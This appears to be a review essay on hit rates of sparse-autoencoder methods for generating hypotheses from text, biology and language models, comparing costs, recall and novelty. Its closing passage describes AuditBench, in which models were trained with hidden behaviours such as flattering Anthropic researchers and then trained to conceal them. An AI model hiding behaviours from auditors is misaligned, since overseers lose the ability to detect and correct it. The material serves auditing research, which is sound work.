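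Movva and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses added to earlier work on Congress. They used a study by Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues that lists 150 phrases typical of Republicans and 150 typical of Democrats. Of the 100 hypotheses Movva's team generated for this comparison, 33 were significant. Counts of the 300 phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 hypotheses raised it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 stayed significant when the regression included the phrase counts. On headlines, all 15 hits had stayed significant under a similar control for five earlier hypotheses.

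A hypothesis can survive such a control without being new. Suppose two careless clerks count the same crowd. Their average is better than either count alone, so a regression that predicts the true size of the crowd will give weight to both counts, although they measure the same thing. Phrase counts and an LLM judge's labels are also imperfect measurements, so a regression can give weight to both even if they measure the same pattern. For example, "oil companies" is on the earlier list as a Democratic phrase, and one of the new hypotheses is that Democrats criticise oil companies or their practices. The hypothesis is clearer than the phrase because it includes what Democrats were saying about the companies. But it could survive the control just by measuring the old pattern more accurately.

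### Cost per hit

Movva and colleagues report the language model cost of generating 20 hypotheses about Congress with each method, at January 2025 prices. They also ran HypotheSAEs without the label check, taking the first label for each feature instead of the best of three. The fourth column below is the cost divided by the number of hits.

| Method | Hits out of 20 | Cost of generating | Cost per hit | Cost per hit with testing |
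|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs, no label check | 14 | $0.15 | $0.01 | $1.58 |
| BERTopic | 10 | $0.19 | $0.02 | $2.22 |
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | $1.29 | $0.09 | $1.55 |
| HypoGeniC | 5 | $11.02 | $2.20 | $6.60 |
| NLParam | 8 | $69.92 | $8.74 | $11.49 |

BERTopic has the lowest cost per hit of the four standard methods, about a fifth of HypotheSAEs' cost. Without the label check, HypotheSAEs is cheaper than BERTopic. NLParam and HypoGeniC are expensive because they have a language model mark the training texts for every hypothesis they consider, while an autoencoder computes all its activations for a text in one step.

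However, the published costs don't include testing. Checking 20 hypotheses on 12,000 held-out excerpts takes 240,000 judgements. The label check in HypotheSAEs took 12,000 judgements (20 features, three labels each, 200 texts per label) and cost about $1.10, so at the same rate, testing costs about $22 for each method. The last column includes this amount, which swaps the top two methods. When testing costs far more than generating, a method whose hypotheses fail less often is cheaper overall, even if they cost more to produce. The difference between $1.55 and $1.58 is too small to matter, since one hit more or less could reverse it.

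Neither column includes the researcher's time, which would soon exceed everything else in the table. Both also give every hit equal weight, even though the two methods' hits overlap. BERTopic's hits on Congress include requests for unanimous consent, the scheduling of votes, immigration and criticism of Republican leaders, all of which HypotheSAEs also found. A researcher who had already run BERTopic would therefore get fewer than 15 new findings from HypotheSAEs. Someone who had run HypotheSAEs first would likewise find that some of BERTopic's hits were repeats, but would still learn that Democrats spoke more about Darfur and Asian Pacific American communities, which are not among HypotheSAEs' 15 hits.

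### Why a high hit rate can mean little

Large samples make small effects significant. In a simple comparison, a concept that appears in a tenth of the 12,000 excerpts passes if the parties' shares differ by about 4.6 percentage points between excerpts with and without it. With 1.2 million excerpts, a difference of less than half a point would be enough. Most concepts that could describe a speech probably differ between the parties by at least that much, so nearly every hypothesis would be a hit, even if a program just picked concepts from a dictionary.

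Some hits in the published lists are this weak on their own. One hypothesis passed even though excerpts that discuss economic growth were only one point more likely to come from a Republican. NLParam's hypothesis about comments on portion size passed with a difference of 0.02 stars. These results may still be meaningful, because the regression compares texts that are alike on the other 19 concepts. NLParam's list also includes generous portions, so what remains may be complaints about small ones, though a reader who sees only "comments on portion size" will not guess that.

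Requiring a minimum effect for a hit, as in Richards's registration, deals with most of this. If a hit on Congress also had to show a difference of at least 10 points, HypotheSAEs would keep 12 of its 15 hits, BERTopic eight of 10, HypoGeniC all five, and NLParam four of eight. This cut-off is arbitrary and was chosen after the results were known, but HypotheSAEs still has the most hits under it. It would also help to label 20 random features from the same autoencoder and test them as a control. If 12 of them passed, HypotheSAEs' original 15 hits would no longer be impressive.

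Under the five levels of hit, all 45 hits are patterns, not effects. The hit rate for causal claims could be much lower, and it can't be measured with a confirmation set of any size.

Researchers can also choose how many hypotheses to include in the denominator. On the Congress data, HypotheSAEs had a hit rate of 75 per cent with 20 hypotheses and 33 per cent with 100. If the longer list contained the same 15 hits, the other 80 hypotheses added only 18, a rate of about 22 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the regression, in which 100 hypotheses have more chances to overlap. Either rate is legitimate to report, but a researcher who generated 100 hypotheses and reported only the top 20 would give a false impression of the tool.

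Near-duplicate hypotheses can also inflate the number of hits. Six of the 15 hits on restaurant reviews concern bad service or the behaviour of staff, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". Each was significant alongside the others, perhaps because they are noisy measurements of the same thing, and a second noisy measurement adds information. A restaurant owner would call them one finding, or two at most. In a fair count, people who don't know which method wrote each hypothesis would group the near-duplicates before anyone sees the results.

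### Findings that the search missed

A hit rate does not measure how many true hypotheses the generator missed. To measure that, researchers need data in which they know every true answer, usually because they planted the answers themselves. They can then calculate recall, the share of those answers that the generator finds.

Movva and colleagues did this with 11,979 Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into 69 narrow topics. They marked an article 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common topics and 0 otherwise, then asked each method for five hypotheses about what the articles marked 1 had in common. A second test used the 15 most common topics, and a third used five topics of bills in Congress. They scored each hypothesis in two ways against the planted topic it matched best. F1 measures how well the two agree on held-out texts. A language model also compared their wording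 and gave 1 for the same idea, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for a different one.

| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics: F1 / wording | Wikipedia, 15 topics: F1 / wording | Bills, 5 topics: F1 / wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| NLParam | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.50 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.30 |

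In the first test, HypotheSAEs recovered two topics exactly, episodes of *The Simpsons* and Atlantic hurricanes. It came close on the other three, with "a New York State Route" for roads in the northeastern United States, "a historical battle" for battles since 1800, and "a rock band or a musical act" for people and groups in music. Strict recall is therefore two out of five, and lenient recall is five out of five. BERTopic missed battles altogether and used more than one of its five places for state highways.

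These tests are easier than most real searches. The planted topics were common and fully determined the outcome, whereas a question in a headline only slightly changes the odds. The team also adjusted which example texts the labelling model saw, so that its labels would be about as narrow as Wikipedia's topics. This is reasonable for a user who knows how much detail they want, but it uses some knowledge of the answers. The team also tuned BERTopic's cluster size, but to predict the outcome.

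*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) reports a similar success. The researchers planted confounders, which are properties of a text that influence both a treatment and its outcome, and repeated the simulation 100 times with a 128-feature autoencoder. When the confounder was whether a text concerned computers, religion or something else, the features selected most often included one for Bible references and one for PC hardware standards. When the confounder consisted of five labels, 25 features were selected in at least 95 of the 100 runs, and the researchers found evidence of all five labels among them. However, they knew what they were looking for, and with 25 features to examine, they had many chances to find something that resembled one of the five labels.

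*HypoForge* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It presents a system of language-model agents that propose and test hypotheses. Each method received a research problem and a data source, and an automatic evaluator checked how many reference hypotheses its list covered. HypotheSAEs covered 21 per cent, HypoGeniC 47 per cent, a language model with a plain prompt 52 per cent and HypoForge 65 per cent. The reference hypotheses were not planted in the data, so a language model could have covered some of them from general knowledge of the subject that an autoencoder lacks. The test is therefore a poor measure of discovery from data, but it suggests that asking a language model is a better way to list sensible hypotheses when they are already familiar.

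The best test would be to plant weak effects in real data. A researcher could choose 20 concepts, such as mentioning a season in a headline, and flip enough outcomes that each concept wins 58 per cent of its deciding pairs. Someone else would then run every generator without knowing the concepts. This would measure recall for effects of realistic size, which could be very different from recall for Wikipedia topics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports low recovery of known features, which is a reason to expect that sparse autoencoders would miss some of the planted concepts.

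### When a follow-up is worth its cost

Whether a given hit rate is good enough depends on what a test costs and what a hit is worth. If a candidate has a chance $p$ of being a hit, a hit is worth $V$ and the test costs $c$, the researcher should follow it up when

$$pV > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{V} .$$

Testing one hypothesis on Congress costs about $1.10. If a hit is worth $20 to the researcher, any candidate with more than a 5.5 per cent chance of being a hit is worth testing. If a laboratory test of a protein costs $5,000 and a confirmed finding is worth $50,000, the chance has to exceed 10 per cent, and the 575 candidates with a hit rate of 11 per cent would barely qualify. If acting on a false hit does damage, the researcher should subtract that damage, multiplied by the chance of a false hit, from the expected value of the test.

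Whether to test another hypothesis depends on that hypothesis's chance of being a hit, not on the average hit rate so far. On Congress, the 80 extra hypotheses would have cost about $88 to test and produced 18 more hits, at about $4.90 each. A researcher who values a hit at $20 should have tested them all, even though this would have cut the hit rate from 75 to 33 per cent. When tests are this cheap, a very high hit rate can be a sign that the researcher stopped too early.

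Other fields accept much lower rates. In high-throughput drug screening, robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds against a biological target, and usually well under 1 per cent are active. This is worthwhile for companies because each test is cheap and one good compound can be extremely profitable. But a compound that is active in a first screen is like a feature that passes the search, not a confirmed hit, and most active compounds fail later.

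Genetics is a closer comparison because a hit there means replication in new people. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed reported links between common gene variants and diseases. Of 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six, or 4 per cent, replicated consistently. Most of those studies were small and tested hand-picked genes at lenient thresholds, so their $\pi$ and $w$ were low and their $\alpha$ was high. Genome-wide studies now test around a million variants in very large samples, with a threshold of 0.00000005, and most of what passes replicates. Geneticists improved their hit rate more by changing sample sizes and thresholds than by having better ideas about genes. The 75 per cent hit rate of HypotheSAEs is likewise partly due to using 12,000 held-out excerpts and outcomes that many properties of a text can predict.

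### Counting the hits that rivals miss

A researcher learns nothing extra from a hit that a method that takes less work would have found anyway. Researchers should therefore decide whether to use a sparse autoencoder by counting the hits it adds to those from other methods. To do this, they would pool the hits from all methods, ask people who don't know which method each hit came from to group the hits that express the same idea, and count the groups that contain only hits from the autoencoder.

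On a rough reading of the published headline lists, six of HypotheSAEs' 15 hits have a counterpart among the rivals' nine hits, including those about surprise, video and questions to the reader. The nine hits without a counterpart include photography, embarrassing situations, environmental issues and actions that help a community. HypotheSAEs has no hit about puns or inspiring transformations, both of which NLParam found. Nine extra findings from 20 tests is a strong result. It is better evidence for the autoencoder than the 75 per cent hit rate, because an easy dataset or a large confirmation set can raise the hit rate but doesn't produce hits that rivals with the same data miss.

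The count depends on the strength of the rival methods, though, because weak rivals leave more for the autoencoder to find alone. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, in which one language model proposes hypotheses and another tests them, over several rounds. ExperiGen had the best predictive accuracy in nine of 10 comparisons, with HypotheSAEs among the methods it beat. It was also the only method to find any significant hypothesis about what makes an image memorable. HypotheSAEs, HypoForge and ExperiGen each performed best in their own papers. ExperiGen's result doesn't contradict the 45 out of 60, because predictive accuracy doesn't measure the number of distinct hits. But a comparison made today should include an agent of this kind and a current language model with a good prompt, as well as BERTopic and word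 counts.

### Neurons as a rival

It should also include the language model's own neurons. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because neurons seemed unreadable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict from each description when that feature or neuron would be active. The predictions were significantly better for the features, which also responded to more specific things.

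Several findings from the autumn of 2026 weaken that argument. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

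Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron is activated by texts that look unrelated, but it adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In *Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of a sparse autoencoder, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse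 in the Neuron Basis*.

Readable neurons may still be hard to use. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that a judge model given a neuron's description can tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of passage, and a neuron is active in 1 per cent of them. In a sample of 10,000, the judge will mark 95 of the 100 active passages and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16 per cent of the marked passages will be right. The calculation is the same as for the 10,000 features. In a reply to both Goodfire pieces, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

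None of these figures is a hit rate. The closest comparison between neurons and an autoencoder comes from HypotheSAEs, which had 45 hits with the autoencoder and 30 with the raw embedding. The entries of an embedding are not neurons, though, and neurons might get more than 30 hits. A neuron's activation passes through a nonlinear step that lets it respond strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others, and nothing similar encourages a single entry of an embedding to stand for one concept.

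Researchers could test whether neurons lead to the same hits by making a small change to the procedure. They would run the headlines through an open language model, record how strongly each pole of each neuron responds, use Lasso to select 20, and keep the labelling, the judge and the confirmation set as they are. Neurons need no extra training, which saves only minutes on a headline collection, where the autoencoders are small, but much more when the subject is a large language model. According to a summary of Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. If the same is true of the features that lead to hits, an autoencoder could keep its 75 per cent hit rate even though researchers could have found almost all of its hits using neurons.

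## Hit rates reported in text data and biology

HypotheSAEs got 45 hits out of 60 in a test with a fixed number of hypotheses and held-out texts. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for unknown patterns in chatbot answers, training data, human preferences, images, proteins and genomes, but most report examples or scores instead of a hit rate. Readers can work out a rough yield for a few of these studies from the published lists.

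### Differences between chatbots' answers

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nick Jiang, Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues, presents a toolkit for analysing text with a ready-made autoencoder. The toolkit runs every text through Llama 3.3 70B, regardless of its source, and feeds that model's internal activations to the autoencoder, which has 65,536 features. To find how one chatbot's answers differ from another's, the team compares how often each feature is active in the two sets and relabels the 200 features with the biggest differences. A language model condenses these into at most ten hypotheses, and an LLM judge then checks every answer against each hypothesis.

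The team made six comparisons. In three, it looked for traits that set Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5 Pro apart from nine other models on 1,000 prompts. In another, it compared LLaVA-Next, which also handles images, with Vicuna-7B, the text model it is based on. In the last two, it looked at how Gemini 2.5 Flash answers programming questions when told that it is being evaluated or is in real use. Both rival methods use a language model to list the differences between the answers to each prompt. One then summarises these lists and the other clusters them.

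A hypothesis counted as verified if the judge found the trait in the target's answers more often by over one percentage point. The autoencoder's hypotheses passed more often than the rivals' in the three comparisons with many models, and about as often in the other three. The rates themselves appear only in a chart, but Jiang and colleagues list every verified hypothesis with its difference, which allows this count:

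| Method | Verified, many models | Verified, two conditions | Total | Difference of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 10 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Language model, summaries | 9 | 23 | 32 | 12 |
| Language model, clusters | 11 | 23 | 34 | 17 |

The other methods found more verified differences, but the autoencoder found more large ones. These totals aren't hit rates, because each method could propose any number of hypotheses up to 60. The lists also vary in quality. The clustering method gave several versions of "explains the algorithm step by step before the code". One of the autoencoder's hypotheses is about punctuation marks at the end of a sentence, phrase or block of code, and nearly every answer contains these.

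A one-point gap is a low threshold. If a trait appears in 20 per cent of both models' answers to 1,000 prompts, chance will produce a gap of more than a point in the predicted direction over a quarter of the time. Two of the autoencoder's four hypotheses about LLaVA-Next passed with gaps of 1.3 and 1.4 points. The comparisons with many models are stricter, because the target model's rate has to exceed the highest rate among nine others. In all six comparisons, however, the judge marked the same answers that had suggested the hypotheses. The verified hypotheses therefore describe patterns in those answers, and nobody had yet confirmed them on new prompts.

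The autoencoder's clearest advantage was that it used fewer tokens. It generated its hypotheses for the three comparisons with many models using 3.5 million tokens, while the other methods used 25.3 and 27.5 million. It processes each model's answers once and reuses the features, whereas the other methods start again for every comparison. In the remaining comparisons, it used roughly half as many tokens as they did.

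Those figures don't include the judge. The reader model used 2.4 million tokens on 10,000 answers, or about 240 per answer. If the judge rereads every answer for each hypothesis, testing ten hypotheses for each of three targets takes 300,000 judgements and at least 72 million tokens. Including the judge raises the autoencoder's total from an eighth of the rivals' to about three-quarters. As with HypotheSAEs, most of the money is spent on testing.

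The team also tested the method on differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from one genre with a random selection from other genres, and chatbot answers with versions rewritten in another tone. GPT-5 rated how well the autoencoder's top five labels matched the true difference, on the same 0 to 1 scale as in the Wikipedia tests of HypotheSAEs. The autoencoder averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. When GPT-5 was simply asked to describe the difference in one sentence, its descriptions scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. The autoencoder had an advantage in this comparison because it had five labels to match against the answer.

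Jiang and colleagues tested one hypothesis on new data. They had searched for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that occurred together more and more often from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. One pair suggested that newer OpenAI models are more likely to treat objects as people when a user asks them to play a character. The team generated 185 new role-play prompts and, using the judge, found the same trend, with GPT-5 treating objects as people almost every time. This is a hit at the level of pattern, but the team don't report how many other trends they considered before choosing this one.

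### Planted correlations

The same toolkit searches for pairs of concepts that occur together unexpectedly. It scores each pair of features $i$ and $j$ by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)} .$$

$P(i)$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which both features are active. The score is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always appear together. Suppose two features are each active in 10 of 1,000 texts. The score is 1 if they are active in the same ten texts and 0.33 if they share only one. The program then discards pairs whose labels have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", because readers would already expect them to appear together.

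To test whether a sparse autoencoder could find known correlations in text, researchers added ten texts to 990 from the Pile, a large public text collection. The added texts were Croatian with many emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, or conservative economic opinions in an academic style. The autoencoder flagged pairs matching the planted correlations, among others. For comparison, a language model read 1,000 texts at a time and listed up to ten correlations. When 1 per cent of the texts were planted, it found the baseball correlation in all ten batches but the Croatian correlation in only one. Across all four correlations (the economic texts contained two), it succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts. With 0.2 per cent planted, it succeeded in one of 40.

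This is good evidence of recall for rare correlations, but the two methods had different tasks. The language model had ten guesses per batch. The autoencoder has more than two billion possible pairs of features, and the team found the relevant ones among the flagged pairs by searching the labels for words such as "Croatian" and "emoji". A user who didn't know the answer would have to read through the flagged pairs, which adds to the time needed to find each hit.

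On real data, the judge's marks supported the autoencoder's pairs more strongly than pairs from the language model or a topic model. The examples were mostly unsurprising. In the Pile, question-and-answer formats co-occurred with software, and biographies with lists of categories, because much of the Pile comes from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia.

### "I hope it is correct"

The toolkit's best-known result concerns Tulu-3, an openly documented language model trained on pairs of prompts and model answers. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers. When they read the examples, they found that many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which explained the correlation. The rival language model had proposed 100 correlations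 in the same data, but not this one.

The team then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. They used the autoencoder to list five properties of prompts that might trigger it, wrote new prompts that varied these properties, and collected Tulu-3's answers. Tulu-3 used the phrase, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model, never did. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered it most, sometimes even when the task was to write computer code.

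This goes further than most of the evidence for sparse autoencoders, because the team changed the prompts and saw the answers change. The claim about triggers therefore counts as a hit at the level of effect. The claim that the training data caused the behavior is slightly weaker, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differs from Tulu-3 in much more than this one phrase. Removing the sentence from the data and retraining Tulu-3 would test that claim directly.

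It is harder to say whether the finding was new. Tulu-3's paper shows that its developers told the model that wrote the training data to end its answers this way, so anyone who had read that instruction could have predicted the phrase. It is unclear whether the developers wanted Tulu-3 itself to repeat it. The least predictable part is that a story problem with several parts could trigger the phrase in answers about programming, which nothing in the instruction suggests.

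Whether a finding is novel therefore depends on which claim a researcher counts and who is judging. An outside auditor can learn a lot from something a model's developers already know, especially if they never published it. But a count of discoveries should not give "the data contain this phrase" the same weight as "these prompts trigger it". The comparison also lacked a simple baseline. Counting phrases that are unusually common in Tulu-3's training answers might well have found the sentence, though it would not have linked it to the properties of the prompts.

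### What people prefer in chatbot answers

Companies collect preference data by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, then train a model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, first posted in October 2025, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the traits that lead people to prefer one answer over the other. For each of seven datasets, they trained an autoencoder with 32 features on the difference between the two answers' embeddings. They labelled the features, dropped labels that did not match the activations on held-out pairs, and tested which traits predicted the choice after controlling for length.

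Movva and colleagues compared the autoencoder with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain people's choices. They took the top ten traits from each method on five datasets. Of the 50 traits from each method, 43 of the autoencoder's and 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were statistically significant. When they put both methods' traits into the same regression, those counts fell to 34 and 21. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, however, all eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's significant traits remained significant in the joint regression, while only four of the autoencoder's did.

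The number of starting hypotheses is unusually clear in this study. Each autoencoder had 32 features, so the ten strongest were not picked from thousands. If no feature were related to people's choices, about eight of the 160 features across the five datasets would pass a 0.05 significance threshold by chance. The hits are associations, and the team state that the traits may not cause the preferences.

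In one dataset, some people had explained their choices in writing. The method had not used these explanations, so they provided another check. A language model judged that 60 per cent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active on the corresponding pair. Random inactive features matched 33 per cent of the time, so the judge was fairly lenient, but the difference is large.

The most useful finding comes from LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots. Answers that refuse a request win 31 percentage points less often there, and the winning answer is often the one with harmful content. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, a model trained to predict preferences improved from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent on a safety test, where guessing scores 25, and its other scores held steady. This result reaches the level of use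 and shows that those votes affect what a model learns, though not why people voted as they did.

Inverse Constitutional AI missed the pattern, which was already partly known. Earlier work had found that training on LMArena votes makes models less safe, and another group had found unsafe votes by prompting language models and clustering the results. The autoencoder went further by identifying the specific pairs responsible, which made the correction possible.

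Another hypothesis that passed its test is easy to misinterpret. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability win 34 points less often. Examples from the data suggest that the topic was irrelevant to many of the prompts. Voters' indifference to the environment is probably not the explanation, since 75 per cent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

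### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect autoencoders to be good at exploring collections. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes. Suppose that a text's embedding $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of theme patterns $W\mathbf{z}$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the total strength of the themes follows an exponential distribution with mean $m$. The most probable strengths for a given text are then those that minimise

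$$\lVert W\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1 , \qquad \mathbf{z} \ge 0 .$$

This is the reconstruction loss with the older sparsity penalty, where $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/m$. The penalty is larger when embeddings are noisy or themes are expected to be weak. The derivation assumes that each text contains many small contributions and that themes occur independently, which is rarely quite true. On this view, a feature is a theme that helps describe a text, and there is no particular reason to expect that it can be used to steer a model.

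They tested the idea by merging autoencoder features into between 50 and 500 topics and comparing them with eight other topic models on five text collections. A language model had to pick out the one word that came from a different topic in a set of six. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time for the autoencoder and 45 per cent for the best rival, and with 500 topics, 40 and 32 per cent. Random guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time. They left out BERTopic, the topic model that came closest to HypotheSAEs in cost per hit, because it gives each document only one topic.

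Coherent topics are easier to turn into hypotheses, but coherence doesn't count as a hit at any level. The applications in the same paper are exploratory too. Girrbach and Akata took 100 topics in four image collections, picked the ten that varied most, and found, for example, that ImageNet has more animals and fewer people than collections taken from the web. ImageNet's makers built it around categories of objects and animals, so this finding is more a sensible check on the method than a discovery.

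They also analysed 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints. Domestic scenes became less common after about 1804, while landscapes and buildings became more common and peaked in the twentieth century. Historians already know that Hokusai and Hiroshige made landscapes popular in the early nineteenth century. To confirm the other trends, researchers would have to define the themes in advance and label a new sample of prints by eye, because the published trends depend on model-written captions.

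### Proteins

An LLM judge can identify almost any concept in a headline, but it can't tell from a protein sequence whether part of the protein binds a metal. Biologists can instead compare features with a curated database, though it covers only what its curators have recorded. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used this method on ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, with amino acids in place of words. They trained autoencoders with 10,240 features on each of the model's six layers and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed proteins.

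In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, both on the 25,000 proteins used to find the matches and on another 25,000. Together, the matches covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons in a layer met the same standard, covering 15 concepts. Comparing the number of features with the number of neurons exaggerates the difference, because a layer has far more features than its 320 neurons. About 25 per cent of features matched a concept, compared with 14 per cent of neurons. The difference in the number of concepts covered is more convincing.

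Simon and Zou also scored narrow features leniently. One feature is active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long, so its ordinary recall is 0.011. They counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised recall to 1. This is a reasonable way to judge what a feature is about, but not whether it marks a domain's boundaries.

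As a null model, they also trained autoencoders on a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of the resulting features matched the biological concepts, though hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The difference between trained and randomized networks is therefore much clearer here than it was for labels of language model features, where random networks often scored about as well as trained ones. This is probably because a random network can pass on which amino acid it received, but identifying a binding site requires information about the surrounding sequence.

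All these matches are hits at the level of fit, for concepts that biologists already had. The closest thing to discovery came from apparent errors, where a feature was active on a protein that lacked the expected database entry. Simon and Zou describe three examples:

| Feature's usual target | Proposed missing entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nudix box, a short metal-binding pattern | The same pattern in one unlabelled protein | A second database, InterPro, lists it |
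| Peptidase S1, a protein-cutting domain | The same domain in one unlabelled protein | InterPro lists it |
| Sites near bound sugar compounds in certain bacterial enzymes | Binding sites for a sugar compound and magnesium | Not yet tested |

The paper doesn't report how many apparent errors were examined to find these three examples, so the two confirmations don't give a hit rate. A match in InterPro can't confirm anything new to biology, because curators must already have recorded the entry. It also shows only that the pattern is somewhere in the protein, not that the feature found the right place. The two confirmed examples are useful for completing Swiss-Prot, but the third, the only one that might be new, is still a hypothesis.

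Researchers could measure the yield without a laboratory by hiding a tenth of Swiss-Prot's entries before matching features to concepts, then counting how many hidden entries the features recover and how many false positives they produce. Testing the third example would take a laboratory experiment. A biologist could change the amino acids at the proposed binding site and measure whether the enzyme still binds the sugar compound, with similar changes elsewhere in the protein as a control.

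In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), the protein study that Peng and colleagues cite, Adams, Bai and colleagues trained simple probes on the features of a protein model to predict properties such as stability at high temperatures. Some of the most predictive features corresponded to causes that biologists already knew, which shows that the method can rediscover real biology. For others with no known function, they suggested possible roles to test in the laboratory.

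Later protein studies vary in how well they separate the search from the test. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* kept its test proteins out of the autoencoder's training, then looked for features more active inside known RNA-binding regions than outside them. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied an autoencoder to a model already trained on measurements of heat stability in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The researchers acknowledge that the features are not independent of that training. A feature that predicts stability in the same measurements partly repeats what the model learned from them, so a proper test needs newly measured nanobodies.

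### Genomes

Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA, and its developers published a sparse autoencoder along with it. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* used Evo 2 to help separate real large-scale changes in a person's DNA from errors in detecting them. The researchers report trying 31 autoencoder designs on a sample of 5,000 changes before training the final one. Readers need this kind of number to judge how much choice went into a result, but few studies of sparse autoencoders give it.

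*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages (viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome), independently tested one of Evo 2's published features. Evo 2's developers had reported that the feature was active on prophages across a wide range of microbes. In *LAMBDA*'s own set of test genomes, the feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was active at a low level almost everywhere, or in places that had nothing to do with prophages.

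After the researchers grouped the activations into regions, the feature's average score was 0.636, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity scored 0.680. The label was therefore broadly right, but the claim that the feature marks prophages across microbes was only partly supported. A biologist using the feature to look for unknown viruses would need to check each region by another method, especially in genomes where the signal is noisy.

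## Hit rates reported in searches of language models

A search for unknown behaviour in a language model is hard to score because nobody has a full list of what there is to find. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on cases where they already know the answers, as Movva and colleagues did with Wikipedia topics. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to misbehave in known ways, then measured how often an AI agent identified the misbehaviour. The agent had a sparse autoencoder in some runs and other tools in others, so comparing the runs shows how much the autoencoder helped.

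### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Flattering the user shows up in most conversations, but some others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else.

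The team trained half the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on invented documents that describe it, 40,000 for each behaviour. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. It trained some only on answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and the rest also on confessions marked as bad. The second method, called KTO, made the models better at concealing the behaviour.

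The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten possible behaviours, and the run succeeded if an LLM judge found the planted behaviour among them. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 for each model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
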